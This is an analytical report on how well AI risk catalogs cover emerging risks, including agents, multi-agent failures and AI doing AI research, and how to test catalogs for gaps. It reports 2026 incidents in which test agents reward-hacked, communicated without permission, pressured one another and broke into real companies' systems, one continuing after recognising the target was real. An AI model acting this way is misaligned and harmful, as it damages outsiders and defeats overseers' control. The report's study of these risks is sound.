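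Frequent publication doesn't guarantee new categories either. The MIT team matched the 2024 interim report and the full report of January 2025 to 11 subdomains each, and neither set included multi-agent risks.

### Reasons to accept some delay

If the editors added every new claim about AI immediately, the catalog would be harder to use. Even the screened frameworks contain many entries that the team could not match to any subdomain, and two of the 43 documents in the first version yielded no usable risks. With weaker screening, coders would spend more time on such material, and readers would find more uninformative entries.

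Screening also limits repetition. Broad frameworks tend to cover the same ground, and none of the nine in version 4 led the editors to add a subdomain. The 69 recommendations the editors rejected between March and December 2025 would probably have repeated much of what the catalog already had, although nobody has published a check.

Stable categories also help auditors, who must score old and new documents using the same definition to tell whether lawmakers are paying more attention to a risk. An auditor who used the MIT team's draft list after its first round of sorting would have scored laws for their coverage of autonomous weapons, a category that disappeared in the next round. By waiting a few weeks, the auditor would have avoided scoring a large set of laws twice.

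A lag also does less harm when catalog makers look ahead. Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk in their 2022 taxonomy as observed or anticipated. In the list that Slattery and colleagues reproduce, half of the 20 risks are anticipated, including help with writing code for cyberattacks. Listing a risk early gives auditors time to check the law before the harm becomes common. The MIT editors do not wait for wide agreement either. They gave AI welfare a subdomain although only two of the 74 frameworks mention it.

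But the Repository's admission rules do little to keep out speculation, because they require a document to be broad and set no standard for its evidence. A long list of imagined dangers can qualify if its author organises it as a general classification of AI risks, while a careful experiment that demonstrates one danger normally cannot.

Screening does not explain most of the delay either. Between the search on 4 April 2024 and the first release that August, the team screened nearly 8,000 records, read 91 documents in full, extracted about 770 risks and built its two taxonomies. Adding nine frameworks is a much smaller job, even for one person. Most of the 11-month median was probably spent waiting for someone to tell the editors about a framework, or waiting for the next release after they had accepted it. The editors could shorten both waits without relaxing their standards.

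## Did the catalogs anticipate the risks of AI agents?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as web browsers, databases and other programs, with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Researchers had been writing about the dangers of agents for at least three years, so we can check how much of this was already in the catalogs.

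### From the first papers to catalogs of agent risks

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists four abilities that agents have and a simple chatbot lacks: operating other software, carrying out long sequences of actions, handing tasks to other agents, and storing information for later use. Checking only single answers will miss some of the resulting risks. For example, an agent may have permission for every step it takes, but the steps together may produce something nobody approved.

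The earliest paper on the harms of agents cited in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2023). In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues published a report on groups of interacting agents, and two months later the MIT editors added a multi-agent category. Also in 2025, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. Two more agent frameworks followed in November and December. According to La Malfa and colleagues, these three lists include agents that misread what a person wants, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

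*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warned in August 2025 that wider use of agents could lead to more accidents. It described how aviation investigators sort the causes of accidents into four levels, from the organisation down to the individual act. By April 2026, the security non-profit OWASP had a "Top 10 for Agentic Applications", and Kurtz and Krawiecka had published a list of 37 risks that arise when companies give AI systems their own accounts and passwords.

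So the first catalogs devoted to agents appeared about two years after the paper by Chan and colleagues. The general catalogs have changed less. Slattery and colleagues write that most frameworks in the MIT Repository focus on language models rather than on agents or groups of agents. Their counts support this if we group generative and general-purpose AI with language models. Of the 74 frameworks, 47 define the type of AI they cover. Of these, 13 concern large language models, ten generative AI and eight general-purpose AI, for a total of 31, or about two-thirds.

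The Repository's multi-agent category also leaves out some risks that worry specialists. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that it covers the incentives between agents and the failures that arise from their interaction, but not how a company issues and withdraws an agent's passwords or who answers for what the agent does. They are right that the category's definition mentions neither. However, they have their own taxonomy to promote, and they stretch the word "agent" when they count the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which a faulty software update caused, among the damage done by ungoverned agents.

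### A catalog of risks from agents at work

La Malfa and colleagues, mostly at King's College London and Nokia Bell Labs, published the most detailed comparison of agent risks with existing catalogs in August 2026. They asked what could go wrong when a company gives an agent part of a particular job.

They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that describes jobs. For each task, they asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write up to five risk scenarios. They told it to consider the agent itself, people's interactions with it, and the effects on organisations and society. For instance, a diagnostic agent judged by the number of cases it handles might put off the difficult ones. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task, and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent helps a worker or replaces one.

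The researchers then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures observed when another team tested a group of live agents. They tried to fit all 8,589 cases into Li and colleagues' taxonomy of generative AI risks, which was based on 499 incidents and which the MIT editors had added in December 2025. They grouped the cases that didn't fit by theme and made new categories for them, much as the MIT team had done. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

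Next, they checked each of the 15 categories against ten earlier classifications, including the MIT Repository, AIR 2024 and the report by Hammond and colleagues. They recorded a full match, a partial match or no match.

- Nine of the ten lists had a category that fully matched discriminatory outcomes. Seven had one for physical risks, and six had one for psychological and social risks.
- Erroneous actions, where an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly, had a full match in only two. This was the largest category, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios.
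- Manipulative behaviour by the agent itself also had a full match in only two, the MIT Repository and the report by Hammond and colleagues. The other eight treat deception as something people do with AI, or leave it out.
- Strategic failures and operational failures, which harm the organisation that uses the agent, had no full match anywhere. Strategic failures were absent from seven classifications and operational failures from eight.

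These results depend on which classifications the researchers chose. Seven of the ten came from an earlier comparison and date from 2019 to 2024, so some are older than today's agents. The researchers left out OWASP's list and Microsoft's taxonomy, the kind of catalog most likely to describe an agent's mistakes. They considered such lists too technical for their purpose, but leaving them out means we can't conclude from the comparison that no catalog had these risks. The researchers also judged the matches themselves, using their own categories.

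Part of the mismatch arises because the workplace taxonomy often sorts risks by consequence, such as a halted production line, while the MIT subdomains often sort them by cause, such as "lack of capability or robustness". A law requiring companies to test whether their agents work reliably would help prevent a halted production line, even though no MIT subdomain mentions such a stoppage. An auditor who needs to know which laws protect a business from its own agents would still have to reread the laws, because the MIT scores don't separate that harm from others.

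### How workers used the catalogs

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether people could use the taxonomies. They gave five risk scenarios to each of 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker classified every scenario under the new taxonomy, Li and colleagues' taxonomy and the MIT taxonomy, and could choose "no good fit". This produced 130 classifications per taxonomy.

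Under the MIT taxonomy, 52% of classifications went into one of the seven domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The researchers called this domain a catch-all and excluded the MIT taxonomy from their head-to-head comparison, because a list can seem easy to use when half the answers are the same. A family doctor in the study said the taxonomy emphasised technical failure rather than danger to patients.

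The workers could classify nearly every scenario with each of the three taxonomies. The researchers report a success rate of 97.7% with their own taxonomy and 96.2% and 96.9% with the other two, a difference of one or two scenarios out of 130. For these scenarios, the older catalogs were too general far more often than they were incomplete.

The 52% figure needs two qualifications. Coverage audits score the MIT taxonomy's subdomains, not its seven domains, so an auditor would have spread the same scenarios over several columns. The researchers also describe the taxonomy as having 23 subcategories, the number it had before April 2025. If the workers used that version, they had no category for multi-agent risks and had to put any scenario about agents interacting in another category.

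The new taxonomy did only slightly better than its closest alternative. Workers rated its ease of use at 5.75 out of 7, against 5.46 for the taxonomy by Li and colleagues. They preferred the new taxonomy in 54 of the 130 comparisons and the other in 30, and had no preference in 46.

### What the language model did not think of

To check the quality of the generated scenarios, La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers from ten occupations to rate scenarios about their own jobs. Each worker rated the ten scenarios for their occupation, so the 450 ratings covered about 100 scenarios, roughly 1% of the total. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356. Average plausibility scores were high, at 4.03 out of 5 from the workers and 4.81 from the model.

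The ratings of novelty were lower. The workers gave the scenarios 2.96 for originality and 3.00 for rarity, near the middle of the scale, while the model gave 1.80 and 1.28. The researchers take the model's low ratings as a sign that the scenarios were realistic, because its training text probably included similar risks. But a list of familiar risks is unlikely to contain many that catalogs lack. The workers' higher ratings don't settle whether the risks were unlisted, because a nurse or an accountant may find a risk original even if specialists listed it years ago.

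The researchers limited the model to five scenarios per task, partly to avoid "highly speculative edge cases". The limit is sensible for a company that wants a usable list, but it also discouraged the model from proposing unprecedented accidents, which would probably have looked speculative beforehand.

One of the 15 categories, "Geopolitical and Security Risks", contains none of the 8,356 scenarios generated by the language model. The researchers created it entirely from recorded incidents. If they had relied on the model alone, their catalog would have lacked a category for the risk that caused the most alarm that summer. The model also wrote only eight scenarios about manipulation by agents, 0.1% of the total.

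Incident databases have the opposite weakness, because they contain only harms that someone noticed and reported, and some harms develop too slowly for that. "Capability erosion", in which workers gradually lose their skills or stop checking what an agent produces, accounts for 21.3% of the generated scenarios, but it doesn't happen on a particular date that a journalist could report.

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The percentages describe what one model wrote in response to one prompt and don't estimate how often agents cause these harms. O\*NET describes American jobs and may miss informal work and conditions in other countries. Many companies use agents in ways that fall between helping and replacing a worker. The researchers also ask whether some risks are so new that a language model would struggle to suggest them. Their study cannot answer this, but the empty security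 category gives a reason to suspect that such risks exist.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide which safeguards they need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one such test went wrong. In May 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a piece of the company's internal software. In early July their activity overloaded that software. Staff rebuilt it, which deleted the messages, and restarted the tests without realising what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

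The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. About 1,200 agents had found one another through the message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

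Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. In an update, OpenAI (2026) said the most capable model involved was a research prototype it never intended to release. The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the answer they needed, but they believed the scoring was stricter than it was.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in six runs. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between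 Anthropic and the firm that provided the tests.

Each of the three incidents involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the system was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. It had considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
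- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Calling the incidents operational failures is fair for the third but less convincing for the first, in which the model kept attacking a system it knew was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5's behaviour in the second fell short of what it wants.

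### Fitting the events into the categories

When these events came to light, the newest version of the MIT Repository dated from December 2025. OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face: reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over one another's goals. The table below compares each of these patterns, and four other features of the two companies' incidents, with the nearest MIT subdomain.

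| Feature | Nearest MIT subdomain | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated on a test | AI pursuing its own goals | Well: the definition mentions reward hacking |
| Agents would not give up on seemingly impossible tasks | AI pursuing its own goals | In general terms |
| Agents communicated without permission | Multi-agent risks | Well: the definition mentions collusion |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Multi-agent risks | In general terms |
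| About 700 agents joined one attack | Multi-agent risks | In general terms |
| Models hacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Well: the definition includes cyber-offence by misaligned or faulty systems |
| Models mistook real systems for a simulation | Lack of capability or robustness | In general terms |
| A company's own tests harmed outsiders | None | No category |

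Another reader might classify a row or two differently, but the last row would be hard to reclassify. The 24 subdomains describe kinds of harm, and none covers harm that a developer causes to strangers while testing a model. The closest is "governance failure", but that would include almost any accident.

The Repository records when a risk occurs in its separate Causal Taxonomy. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted, 13% occur before an AI system is deployed and 62% after. In March 2026, four months before the disclosures, they cautioned that too much attention to the later stage "may blind us to threats from development itself". But the MIT audit scores laws on the 24 subdomains, so its coverage rankings don't show whether a law addresses risks that occur before deployment. A law that applies only after a company releases a product could score well on security and dangerous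 capabilities but have no effect on a test of a research prototype.

The subdomain whose name fits best, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", is a poor match. It belongs to the domain on malicious actors, and its definition concerns people who use AI to attack others, but no person chose the victims in July. "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers the weaknesses that the agents exploited, but it was written for attacks on AI systems, and in July the AI systems did the attacking. A law that requires companies to protect their models from hackers would count fully as coverage of that subdomain, which is one of the best covered in the MIT map.

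AIR 2024, which draws mostly on rules for customers, would have been less help. An auditor using it would probably have had to record both companies' incidents as customer misuse, even though no customer was involved.

Incident databases met the same difficulty when they labelled the events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects and classifies AI incidents automatically. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* had proposed a definition of an AI incident that covers harm from developing AI systems as well as from using them, so harm during testing was within its scope. But the monitor also has to label each event. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, a term more often used for power grids and hospitals. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach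 Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives the AI systems' task as "event/anomaly detection", which is a defender's work, although Claude was the attacker. An AI system writes these labels, and according to the monitor's pages they don't represent the OECD's official views, so the second label may be a mistake.

A catalog can't anticipate every detail of an accident, and nobody should expect it to have separate categories for seven agents and 700. A detail belongs in a catalog only if a rule written without it would fail. The involvement of several agents meets this test, because a safeguard that monitors each agent separately may detect nothing alarming when one agent leaves a note, another finds a password and a third uses it. The timing also meets it, because many rules could reasonably start at a product's release and would miss anything that happened earlier.

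### Missing, too general or neglected

Of the eight features in the table, three had a category that named them, four had one that described them in general terms, and only one had none. These counts depend on how one divides up the events, and they come from accidents at two companies, both involving hacking. Still, they are consistent with the workplace study, where people could place nearly every scenario but put half of them under one broad heading.

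Some of the missing detail already existed in narrower catalogs. In April 2026, Kurtz and Krawiecka described agents passing instructions and passwords to one another without reliable checks on whom to trust. They were writing about agents that a company deliberately connects, but OpenAI later found something similar. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised programs on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes. The Repository would probably exclude a list devoted to passwords and accounts, because its rules bar documents about a single kind of risk.

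Three of the eight features belong to multi-agent risks, a category the Repository had listed for 15 months before the attack on Hugging Face. By April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had placed it among the five categories that the fewest documents cover. An official who read that result would have known three months before the attack that lawmakers were paying little attention to groups of agents. In this case, the catalog included the risk and the audit found the gap in coverage. More attention probably would not have prevented the attack, because most of the documents in the MIT map are American proposals and a new law usually takes longer than three months to have any effect.

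One of OpenAI's own teams had also noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant these were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had by then documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. For multi-agent risks, at least, a better catalog would have made little difference, because the category existed and OpenAI's staff had already seen the behaviour.

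## Did the catalogs anticipate AI doing AI research?

AI-driven AI research is the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems, for example by writing training code, running experiments and judging the results. If the new system does this work better than its predecessor, it can help build an even better one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design ever better machines. In 2001 and 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, defined recursive self-improvement more narrowly, as improvement in a system's capacity to improve rather than in its performance on a task.

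Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea of AI recursively improving itself was abstract and futuristic until recently. Today's systems are good enough at programming, mathematics and sustained work to make it plausible, he writes, and AI companies are starting to pursue it. Catalog makers had decades of notice, but the MIT catalog has no category for this risk.

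### What could go wrong

One danger is that progress becomes too fast for people to oversee. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model thoroughly. Its testers can keep up if it builds one new model a year, but if AI systems doing its research cut the interval to one month, the company must hire more testers, skip some tests or wait. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which safety measures become obsolete faster than people can replace them and a system becomes superintelligent within weeks. That timescale is conjecture, but the testing problem would arise even if progress were much slower.

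A flaw can also pass unnoticed from one model to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains why some changes matter more than others. If a system corrects its work during a single task and then forgets the correction, any mistake in it ends with that task. If the system saves the change, the mistake affects later tasks, and if it changes the procedure that produces or approves future updates, the mistake can affect every later version. For example, a model that grades training material might favour answers that merely look correct. Its successor would learn from those answers and might then grade the material for the next model. Better test scores would not rule this out, because a system can improve at its work without staying safe.

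The third danger is that companies use powerful systems in their own laboratories before anyone outside has seen them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how such systems differ from products. Companies often use versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let a system read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Users, journalists and outside researchers learn of a product's faults by using it, but they can't use a system that is kept inside the company.

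### How far the laboratories have got

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who reported that AI had generated about 90% of the company's code and that Claude had a "very active role in designing the next Claude". In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two figures probably measure different things, so they don't establish a trend.

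OpenAI measures its progress by two goals from its head, Sam Altman, who wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, meaning it had a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set its research priorities.

A large share of the code does not imply an equally large gain in research speed. If writing code takes a fraction p of researchers' time and AI makes that part k times faster, then

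overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

If writing code took 40% of research time and AI made it ten times faster, research would run about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times, because people would still spend as long as before choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. This limit rises as AI takes over those tasks too, so the range of work AI can do is a better guide to the speedup than the share of code it writes.

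*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) makes a related objection. Self-improvement is recursive only if the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for further gains, and more AI participation in research does not show that they do. The paper calls it uncertain whether AI systems could sustain such a process with little human direction, because they are still limited on long, complex tasks.

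However, not all three dangers depend on a complete loop. A model can pass a flaw to its successor as soon as it helps to train it, and companies already use their models in-house. Only the most extreme forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend on AI doing nearly all the research.

### From a pathway to a capability

The risk appeared early in the literature from which the MIT team built its catalog. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015, published in workshop proceedings in 2016) sorted the ways an AI system might become dangerous into eight pathways, based on whether it happened before or after deployment and whether it happened on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently. The paper discussed recursive self-improvement under the two "independently" pathways.

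Yampolskiy considered self-improvement from a simple "seed" one of the most likely routes to superintelligence. He warned that such a system might pursue its own goals and need ever more resources. He also noted that his table's distinction between before and after deployment is "very blurry" for a self-improving system, and that it might be better to ask whether the system has yet reached advanced capabilities. Under another pathway, he described an unsafe AI that its makers do not plan to release from the laboratory, but that escapes with someone's help.

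Yampolskiy anticipated this only in part. He had in mind a single system that modifies itself and did not discuss a company that uses AI systems as researchers. He thought that people who design harmful AI on purpose were the most important problem. The words "recursive self-improvement" appear only in his explanations, not in the table's headings, so someone who copied only the headings would have lost them.

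Slattery and colleagues started their Causal Taxonomy from this table because it was simple, often cited and clearly defined. They first sorted Yampolskiy's causes by whether they were inside or outside the AI system and whether anyone intended the result. At this stage, one of their examples of an internal cause was an AI that became superhuman through recursive self-improvement.

When the coders tried the scheme on real entries, they found "cause" too broad and noticed that they were mostly recording who had acted. They replaced it with "actor" and later with "entity", which can be human, AI or other. The final taxonomy sorts risks by entity, intent and timing. A system that improves itself with unintended results after deployment goes into the same cell as a chatbot that accidentally gives a false answer. That cell holds 14% of the risks the team could sort. The change made coding more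 consistent, but readers can no longer look up self-improvement in the taxonomy.

The Domain Taxonomy, which auditors use, does mention AI doing AI research. Its subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" lists eight abilities that could help cause mass harm: deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances) and self-proliferation (copying itself and obtaining resources). The team's supplementary notes describe the subdomain in four paragraphs, with one sentence on AI development. That sentence says AI systems may learn to build dangerous new models or make existing ones more destructive, but it does not mention the pace of progress or inherited flaws.

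Other parts of the risk are spread across the catalog.

| Danger | Nearest MIT categories | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Progress outruns oversight | Governance failure; dangerous capabilities | The first describes slow regulation and the second lists AI development, but neither connects them |
| Flaws pass from model to model | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness | Neither definition mentions inheritance |
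| Use inside a laboratory before release | None of the 24 subdomains; "pre-deployment" in the Causal Taxonomy | Audits score only the subdomains |

Slattery and colleagues did not file even Yampolskiy's paper under dangerous capabilities. They matched it to four subdomains: security vulnerabilities, fraud and manipulation, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. The framework on AI scientists that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in December 2025 is not in the category either. It covers chemistry, biology and other sciences, and Slattery and colleagues matched it to privacy, weapons, environmental harm and robustness.

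### What "before deployment" leaves out

Slattery and colleagues at MIT placed 13% of the risks before deployment and 62% after it. The other 25% fit neither group because they span both periods or have no clear date. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using a product. By that definition, risks from an AI system that does research only for the company that built it still fall before deployment, however much research it does.

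Few of the risks before deployment involve an AI system acting by itself. Risks that an AI system causes unintentionally before deployment make up 2% of the total, and those it causes intentionally or without a clear intent make up less than 2% each. Risks before deployment more often come from human decisions, such as a poor choice of training data. In the dangerous capabilities subdomain, the team placed 10% of the entries before deployment, 45% after it and 45% in neither group. The subdomain holds about 5% of all the risks, or roughly 75 entries, so fewer than ten describe a dangerous capability that causes problems before release.

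These are shares of entries, so an author who lists 20 kinds of offensive output adds more to the total than one who describes a single laboratory accident. Some of the entries with no specified timing may also apply inside laboratories. But a safety officer who filtered the Repository for risks before deployment would find little about AI systems helping to develop their successors.

The split between risks before and after deployment is also a poor fit for this kind of research. Customers use Claude, and it also writes code for later versions of Claude, so a flaw in it might count as a risk after deployment for the current model and before deployment for the next. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing categories simplify the continuous cycles in which companies now release, monitor, retrain and update models. Yampolskiy's suggestion to divide risks by capability would have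 avoided this problem, but someone would have had to decide when a capability is advanced.

### Company policies and laws

The large laboratories treat AI doing AI research as a separate risk, which the best-known public catalog does not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, tracks AI self-improvement as a category alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also set thresholds for AI research, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

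An audit can hide the difference between a limit on AI self-improvement and a limit on other dangerous capabilities. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) matches the risks that OpenAI's framework prioritises to MIT's 24 risk subdomains. A limit on self-improvement fits most naturally under "dangerous capabilities", where it earns the same mark as a limit on cyber-offence. A company that dropped its threshold for AI research but kept the one for hacking could therefore keep its mark.

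Laws vary more. Kwon and Casper examined whether each of four legal frameworks, as of January 2026, applies to a system that a company uses only in-house.

| Framework | Does it reach in-house use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Exempts systems made solely for scientific research; the company judges which changes call for a new assessment |
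| California's SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | Does not define "extensively", a key term for when duties apply; no independent check of company reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, explicitly | Same undefined term; companies register, but their internal systems do not |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Enforcement begins only at external release | Regulators must already know which company to investigate |

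Kwon and Casper consider the European exemption narrow, but a company might argue that it covers a system built only to run AI experiments. A system that also writes code for commercial products presumably would not qualify.

The bill directs officials to test for "loss-of-control scenarios" and for systems that might escape human oversight. These are the dangers people fear most from self-improving AI, yet a company could run such a system in-house without triggering enforcement. Even the two state laws are poorly suited to systems that change continuously. Both require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither specifies which changes call for an updated report before the next one is due. A company whose AI systems do research and improve one another every week could comply while sending the regulator an outdated description.

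### Two audits of the same documents

An audit that uses the single MIT category for dangerous capabilities would report moderate coverage. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses the scores of 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents. Of these, 123 (18%) mention dangerous capabilities, and 40 (6%) have good coverage, meaning that they describe specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's wider map, the category is in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so an official who looks only at the extremes will not notice it.

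Nobody has published an audit of AI-driven research alone, but these figures limit what one could find. A document that addresses AI systems developing AI should also count under dangerous capabilities, so at most 123 documents can mention the subject and at most 40 can cover it well. The number could be as low as zero. If each of the 123 documents dealt with only one of the eight capabilities, and they were evenly spread, about 15 would concern AI development, which is 2% coverage. That estimate is probably too high, because legislators worried about hacking, weapons and deception long before they had heard of automated AI researchers.

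A catalog can get credit for covering dangerous capabilities without mentioning AI doing AI research. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from comments on Reddit, a discussion site, and compared it with the MIT subdomains. It marked dangerous capabilities as "partially covered" because the taxonomy had entries about cyberattacks, malware, deception and propaganda, none of which concern AI development. This omission is unsurprising, because people post about harms they have experienced, and few Reddit users work in AI laboratories.

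Severity estimates have the same defect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the full survey of 272 experts. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue, and the category tied with competitive dynamics for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The experts rated all eight capabilities together, so these figures might reflect fear of AI-designed weapons, of self-improving systems or of both. The paper's full definition of the category includes AI development, but a footnote explaining the category omits it from its five examples. An auditor can say that the whole category deserves attention, but not how much of the danger comes from AI research.

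A separate column would create other problems, starting with its name. "AI development" means something an AI system does in the MIT definition, but something companies do in most laws. Nearly every document in AGORA mentions developing AI, and the MIT team's scoring model gives too much credit for matching vocabulary, so it could rank a column called "AI development" among the best covered in the table. A narrower name, such as "AI systems that carry out AI research", would reduce the confusion.

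The column could also understate protection. Under the rules that Hung and colleagues describe, a document gets a mark only if it addresses the risk itself. California's law might get no mark if it never mentioned AI systems that do research, even though its duties to report on internal use would apply to a laboratory that used them. An auditor would need a second column, showing whether a law's duties begin before release, to find out whether the law covers AI systems while they do research.

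## How can a catalog be tested for missing risks?

A tester who already suspects that a risk is missing can search the catalog for it. The MIT catalog, for example, has no category for AI systems doing AI research. Omissions that nobody suspects are harder to find because the tester has to compare the catalog with a second source, such as another list, a sample of documents or a collection of accidents. The result depends heavily on which source the tester picks.

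### Checking a catalog against another full list

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has a risk taxonomy with 70 subcategories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares it with other frameworks in two directions.

The eight categories that Eticas publishes were first compared with 18 outside frameworks. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in ten or more frameworks, and environmental impact in only four. This comparison shows how many other organisations share Eticas's concerns, but it can't show what Eticas left out, because it covers only Eticas's own categories.

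They then started from an outside list, NIST AI 600-1, which the US standards institute published in July 2024. It lists twelve areas of risk from generative AI, including false output, data privacy and help with chemical or nuclear weapons. Eticas directly covered seven of the twelve, partly covered four, and did not cover intellectual property.

Checking each entry in one catalog against another reveals only the risks that the second catalog lacks. Suppose one catalog lists privacy and security, and another lists privacy, security and copyright. A tester who starts from the shorter catalog finds both of its entries in the longer one and sees no problem. The tester has to start from the longer catalog to notice that the shorter one lacks copyright.

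Galdon Clavell and her co-authors decided not to add a category for intellectual property. An Eticas subcategory already covered one part of the problem, models that reveal confidential or proprietary information, and they thought an audit of a system couldn't measure copyright and patent questions. They named the gap rather than claim a weak match, which is sensible because a tester who accepts loose matches can make almost any catalog look complete.

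Comparing a catalog with an outside list can only reveal missing risks that the outside list contains. In Eticas's own comparison, nothing in NIST AI 600-1 matches the company's category for AI agents. If Eticas had never added that category, the comparison would still have shown seven areas covered, four partly covered and one missing. Comparing the catalog with OWASP's list of agent risks would have revealed the omission.

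The matches also depend on judgement, and Eticas, which sells audits, made them itself. It recorded no match between its agent category and the MIT Repository, but that category includes coordination failures and conflicting goals among agents, which the Repository has listed under multi-agent risks since April 2025. Another reader would probably have recorded at least a partial match. Outsiders can't recheck all the matches, because Eticas publishes only 32 of its 70 subcategories.

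A tester can check the catalog against several outside lists of risks, preferably recent ones by people in different fields. Lists that draw on the same sources add little, because they tend to omit the same risks.

### Labelling a sample without the catalog

A tester can also describe a sample of real material without using the catalog's categories, then check whether any description fits none of them. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried this in *The AI Risk Observatory* while studying which AI risks companies disclose in their annual reports. They had 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies and ten risk categories of their own, such as cybersecurity and workforce impacts.

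The researchers gave a language model 100 passages about AI risk and asked it to make up its own labels, without reference to the ten categories in their taxonomy. The model processed 96 of them and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates, such as one for exposure to AI fraud and another for the risk of fraud using generative AI. The researchers merged these by hand into eight themes. Six matched a category directly. The other two, data governance and model ethics, had no exact match, so the researchers put them with the nearest categories, regulation and reputation. They concluded that their taxonomy omitted no major theme in the sample.

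Someone else might have given data governance its own category. The free labels kept the old categories from influencing the analysis only until the merging step, when the researchers compared the themes with the list they were testing.

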